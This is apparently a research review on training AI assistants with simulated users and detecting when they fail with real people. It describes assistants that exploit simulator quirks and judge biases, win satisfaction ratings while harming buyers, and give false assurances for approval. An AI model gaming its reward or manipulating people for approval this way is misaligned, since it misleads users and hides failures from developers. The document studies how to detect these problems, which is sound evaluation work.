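Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, chose which questions to ask, read prepared answers and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

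| Training | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The differences in second ratings, utility and regret were all statistically significant. This is strong evidence that people can be satisfied with an assistant at first and recognise that it harmed them once they know the facts.

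The test suited the method because each purchase had one clear requirement and participants learned the result within minutes. But people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a suitable product could keep a good rating. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to do something close to this after screening.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes give the assistant no incentive to mislead, because its words do not affect those errors. This holds for false assurances, but consistent errors can still teach the assistant to make bad recommendations. If the model of the world wrongly gives every guesthouse in Alfama a lift, training will reward the assistant for sending Ruth to one that has none.

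Hindsight also helps only when there are facts to reveal. In the shop example, the researchers knew each customer's requirement and every product's features, so they could have scored the outcome directly. When such a record exists, it is probably better to score the outcome from it and use satisfaction only for what it omits, such as how tiresome the conversation was. The essay writer has no settled tone, so there is no comparable fact to reveal after the draft is finished.

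When the outcome is unknown in advance, a service can observe what users do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour at different times instead of one positive reaction. Developers can then reward the assistant for some behaviours and penalise it for others. For example, a hotel service might reward it when a user completes a stay and penalise it when a user complains or requests a refund.

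## Testing whether the assistant has learned to serve people or its simulator

An assistant trained with a simulated user learns whatever earns reward, which can include exploiting the simulated user's quirks without serving people better. This is called simulator exploitation. Suppose the language model playing Ruth lists all four of her requirements whenever the assistant writes "Please confirm your full requirements". The assistant will learn to write that sentence often, and its bookings for the simulated Ruth will be correct, but a real traveller might not know which requirements it means.

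Two other problems can make a high-scoring assistant disappoint people. The first is judge exploitation, in which the assistant learns to give every user what the judge overrates, such as long replies with headings. The second is that conversations with people can differ from those in training. If every simulated user wrote full sentences, the assistant has had no practice with replies like "nah the other 1". Manipulation for approval is a separate problem, because a false assurance that wins over a simulated user may also win over a person.

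### How each problem would look in the results

The table uses invented numbers for a trained assistant's gain over the untrained one, on a scale of 100.

| Problem | Training simulator and judge | Training simulator, new judge | New simulator, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploitation | +20 | +18 | −2 |
| Judge exploitation | +20 | +1 | +19 |
| Unfamiliar conversations | +20 | +18 | +8 |

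A new judge can also reveal some cases where the assistant exploits the simulator. For example, a careful judge may notice that a booking is wrong even though the simulated user said it was satisfied.

Exploiting the training simulator and lacking practice with a new one both reduce an assistant's gain with the new simulator, so distinguishing them requires more evidence. Testing at intervals during training helps, because an assistant that lacks practice stops improving with the new simulator, while one that is getting better at exploiting its training simulator may get worse. An assistant that exploits its training simulator should also outperform other assistants when all are tested with that simulator. Lack of practice should hurt performance more late in a conversation, when the exchange has moved further from anything in training.

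### LOGIGEN: a predictable user and a varied one

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested for simulator exploitation directly. They generated more than 20,000 tasks in which an agent changes a database on a user's behalf. The reward compares the database with the correct final version:

P = 1 − min(D, D₀) / D₀

D is the number of rows that still differ, and D₀ is the number that differed at the start. The reward for each action is the change in P, or a penalty if the action breaks a rule. If four rows differ at first and the agent corrects one, P rises from 0 to 0.25 and the reward is 0.25. No language model scores the conversation, so the results cannot be explained by the agent exploiting a judge model.

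Zeng and colleagues varied the simulated user's temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. They then tested each agent on τ²-bench with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 as simulated users.

| Temperature in training | Training reward | Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Test with GPT-4.1 |
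|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rises faster | High throughout | Retail score peaks around steps 600–700, then falls sharply |
| 1.0 | Lower | Stable | Stable or improving, and ends above the other agent |

A developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have chosen the agent trained at 0.1. The decline with GPT-4.1 is consistent with simulator exploitation, because the agent lost ability it had already shown.

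Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they do not identify any. An agent trained on nearly identical messages may also lose the ability to handle different ones. The higher training reward is weaker evidence for their explanation than the decline is, because a predictable user is easier to serve even if the agent has learned no such phrasings.

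The same concern applies to the paper's main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench compared with 40.7% for the original model. Zeng and colleagues trained that agent at a temperature of 1.0, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing.

### Four simulators and one training procedure

Suh and colleagues asked whether a better simulator produces an assistant that people prefer. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

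- The basic role-played simulator follows the instructions written for CollabLLM's simulated user.
- Another role-played simulator has the same instructions but starts with a real person's first message from WildChat.
- A more varied version also draws a persona at random. It may be impatient, type carelessly or ask for things the assistant cannot do.
- The fine-tuned simulator trained on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, following the method behind UserLM. It also starts with a real first message.

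All rollouts in a GRPO group had the same persona. Each training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total. A tie counted as half a win.

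| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped. Training with the basic role-played one produced no detectable gain, though a small gain remains possible. With this margin of error, the study would fail to detect a true win rate of 55% about one time in three.

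Unlike the basic role-played simulator, the fine-tuned one started from real first messages, so the human results for these assistants cannot separate the effect of those messages from the effect of fine-tuning. The study did not include the stronger role-played simulators.

The side-by-side choices also favour replies that look good immediately, because people judge a clarifying question against a finished draft before seeing how the question helps. After the first turn, each assistant may also be continuing from the other's reply. The study is therefore good evidence about which replies people prefer, but only weak evidence that either assistant learned to find out what people want.

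### Personas and simulator size

Suh and colleagues used WildBench to compare all four simulators. Three language models not used in training judged whether each reply met the requirements on its checklist.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
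| Role-play with a real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Personas brought no clear gain, although Suh and colleagues cite them as an example of a change that improves role-played simulators. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained without them, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Starting the role-play with a real user's first message helped more, and it requires only a collection of chats. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 60.0% of comparisons against the one trained with role-play that started this way.

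WildBench's tasks come from held-out WildChat conversations, which may favour a simulator trained on WildChat. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was greatest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in maths or coding. This pattern is consistent with rewarding the assistant for accommodating users, which does little to improve its problem-solving.

Using a more capable model to role-play the user did not significantly improve the assistant. With personas, the assistant met 57.7% of requirements after training with the original 14-billion-parameter model, 57.5% with a newer model of the same size and 59.2% with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. After training with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Larger fine-tuned simulators predicted people's messages better, whereas a more capable role-playing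 model may only write more fluently.

### The same assistants with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also had every assistant talk with every simulator, and they added a held-out simulator fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The columns show how each assistant was trained. The scores are the training judges' averages, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real first message | Real first message and personas | Fine-tuned |
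|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Real first message and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out, fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 20 points with its own simulator but 12 with the fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to optimisation for a narrow range of simulator behaviour.

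The table shows little sign that the assistant learned a trick that works only on the basic role-played simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did just as well with the basic one, at 88.7 against 88.5, though scores this high may leave little room for a difference. Lack of practice explains the results at least as well. The assistant trained with a real first message but no fine-tuning fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, while the gap stayed about the same with the simulator it had trained with.

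### A gain that people did not see

The remaining 12 points are harder to explain. The assistant trained with basic role-play rose from 60.9 to 72.9 with an unfamiliar simulator, yet people did not detectably prefer it to the untrained assistant. Adapting to quirks of the simulator it trained with cannot easily explain this gain, unless the fine-tuned simulator has the same quirks because both started from the same Qwen model.

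The training judges are the most likely explanation. They are instructed to reward thorough, clear replies that match the user's aim, and an assistant can learn to look thorough. Participants often praised this assistant's complete drafts and clean structure, but also called it stiff and full of bullet points. The new judges on WildBench gave it a much smaller advantage, with 53.6% of requirements met against 51.1%.

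This does not prove that the assistant learned to exploit the judges, because the simulated conversations covered many subjects while people only wrote texts, and a higher average score need not mean more wins in direct comparisons. Rescoring the simulated conversations with the WildBench judges would show how much of the 12 points remains, and asking people to rate a sample of them would test the judges.

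Suh and colleagues propose testing across simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. In their results, this method correctly picked the best assistant, but it also predicted a clear gain from basic role-play that tests with people did not confirm. The method also cannot reveal faults in the judge, because it changes only the simulator.

### Why CollabLLM's study came out differently

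CollabLLM also trained with a role-played simulator, and its study with 201 people had positive results. Suh and colleagues took the instructions for their judges and basic simulator from CollabLLM and largely followed its human study. The conflict between their results is therefore surprising, though several differences could explain it.

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Task success and interactivity, minus length, judged by looking ahead from each reply | Judges' helpfulness score for the whole conversation |
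| Training tasks | Documents, code and maths with reference answers | General chats with a summary of the user's aim |
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Source of better replies | GPT-4o's replies, then the model's own | The model's own replies |
| Human test | Each person rated one assistant | Each person chose between two replies at every turn |

The reward and GPT-4o's replies seem the most important differences, since either could improve the assistant even if it learned little from the simulated user. In CollabLLM's human test, a question could also improve the final document before participants rated it.

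The conflict may be smaller than it appears. CollabLLM's gain over the best baseline was small enough to be due to chance, and Suh and colleagues' margin does not rule out a modest benefit from role-play. Training with CollabLLM's reward and each of the four simulators would show whether the reward or the simulator matters more.

### MIMESIS: training with a less cooperative user

One remedy is to build a simulated user that behaves more like a difficult person. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters on the user's side of human conversations. They added examples from ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people explain why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The simulators learn from these examples to write a private thought before each public message.

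Reinforcement learning then teaches the simulator 13 behaviours found in those conversations, such as judging by unstated criteria, changing the requirements a little at a time, and giving unhelpful answers to clarifying questions. The reward depends on whether the behaviour appears, comes at a suitable moment, sounds natural and fits the task. The simulator loses points for saying it is impatient instead of acting impatiently.

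Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people, but on 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general models play the customer. With purpose-built simulators, the rate stays within 10.3 points of the rate with people. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% rate for GPT-5.2 with people. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap may be due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2, rather than to simulated customers being easier to serve.

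They then froze the 9-billion-parameter simulator and used it to train an agent in five of UserRL's eight environments, keeping the other three for testing. They trained another agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. Nine other language models played the users in the test.

| Training of the agent | Average score | Range over nine users |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 24.51–27.59 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS | 29.54 | 27.21–31.10 |
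| GRPO with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 29.72–32.53 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the other agent with every user. It led by 4.25 points even with GPT-5.6, which is closely related to the model the other agent trained with.

The coached version uses the simulator's private thought and next message. A coaching model turns them into a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent sees the note h and recalculates the probability of each token y in the original reply, and training then reinforces the token with weight

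w = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log π(y | H, h) − log π(y | H)

H is the conversation so far, and β sets how strongly the note affects the weight. With β = 1, a token whose probability the note raises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a weight of 0.75, and one whose probability it lowers from 0.6 to 0.2 gets 0.25. The coaching term therefore still reinforces tokens that the note makes less likely, but less strongly. The deployed agent sees no notes.

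Testing with nine users is much better than testing with one, but all nine are language models, so the comparison does not show that the assistant would serve people better. Two of them, Ditto-8B and Osim-8B, also come from projects whose training methods overlap with MIMESIS. All nine scores come from the same trained agents, so they do not count as nine repetitions of the experiment. An agent from a lucky training run could do well with every user.

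### Calibrated interactive training

Another remedy is to fine-tune the simulator on example conversations before using it. It comes from Wang and colleagues, the team that tried to reproduce CollabLLM with a Gemma model. For an assistant that takes H turns, they prove a limit on the difference between its expected reward with people and with a simulator:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ, for i from 0 to H − 1

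R_max is the largest possible reward per turn. δᵢ measures how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ from people's, from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. If δᵢ is 0.1 at every turn, the limit is 1.5 times R_max for five turns and 5.5 times R_max for ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors can grow with the square of the conversation's length.

That growth comes from adding up a reward at every turn. Their own experiments give one reward at the end, so the same argument limits the error to R_max Σ δᵢ, which is 0.5 for five turns and 1 for ten. This limit grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

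The formula also assumes that the assistant stays the same, but training changes it and may lead it into conversations where the simulator is least realistic. Suh and colleagues propose simulating only a few turns from points in real conversations, or retraining the simulator on people's conversations with the new assistant.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to edit documents and tutor students in maths. The values after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

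| Training | Documents, BLEU | Maths, accuracy | Tokens per document conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 | 2,470 |
| Fixed conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 | 3,090 |
| Role-played simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 | 4,000 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 | 2,270 |

Training with the role-played simulator made the documents worse and the conversations much longer, even though the reward was the BLEU score itself. Training with the calibrated simulator avoided both problems. In maths, its advantage over role-play is small compared with the variation between runs.

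The experiment provides little evidence about how well the method would work with people. The introduction describes training the simulator on real human conversations, but the training examples came from Qwen3-235B playing the user. The same model played the user in the tests and judged the maths answers in both training and testing. Calibration therefore made the training user resemble the test user, which would help the assistant in the tests even if neither user resembled a person. The method needs another test with human conversations and a judge from outside the Qwen family.

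### A test procedure

A developer can run the cheap checks first and reserve people for assistants that pass them.

1. Keep at least two simulators out of training. They should come from different model families, and one should have learned from human messages. Give every assistant the same hidden goals and opening messages, include the untrained assistant, and repeat the test throughout training. A score that rises with the training simulator and falls with a held-out one is a reason to stop.
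2. Score the same conversations with judges that had no part in training, and use a rule instead of a judge where the goal allows it, such as whether the hotel has a lift. Compare the old and new judges separately for each simulator. If the gain survives a new simulator but not a new judge, changing the simulated user will not fix it.
3. Read transcripts without knowing which assistant wrote them. Look for repeated phrases, users who volunteer details nobody asked for, and conversations that end before the work is done. Besides the cases where scores disagree most, read a random sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing a pattern that occurs in 2% of conversations, a reader needs 149 of them.
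4. Have people compare the trained and untrained assistants blind, on tasks of their own, with the order chosen at random.

The number of people depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose the true win rate p is 55%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent choices is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

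For p = 0.55, the required number of choices is (0.980 + 0.419)² / 0.0025, or 783. For p = 0.58, the rate Suh and colleagues found for the fine-tuned simulator, 305 would be enough.

Five choices from one person are worth less than five from different people, because the person's tastes affect all of them. If m is the number of choices per person and ρ the correlation between them, the study needs

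n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

people. With five choices each, that is 157 people if the choices are unrelated and 282 if ρ is 0.2. A pilot study can estimate ρ.

For an assistant meant to discover unstated goals, it is better to have each person complete a whole task with each assistant, see how the results turn out, and then choose between the assistants. Each person makes only one choice, so the study needs 783 people. Paying each of them the $10 that Suh and colleagues paid for about 40 minutes would cost $7,830 before fees.
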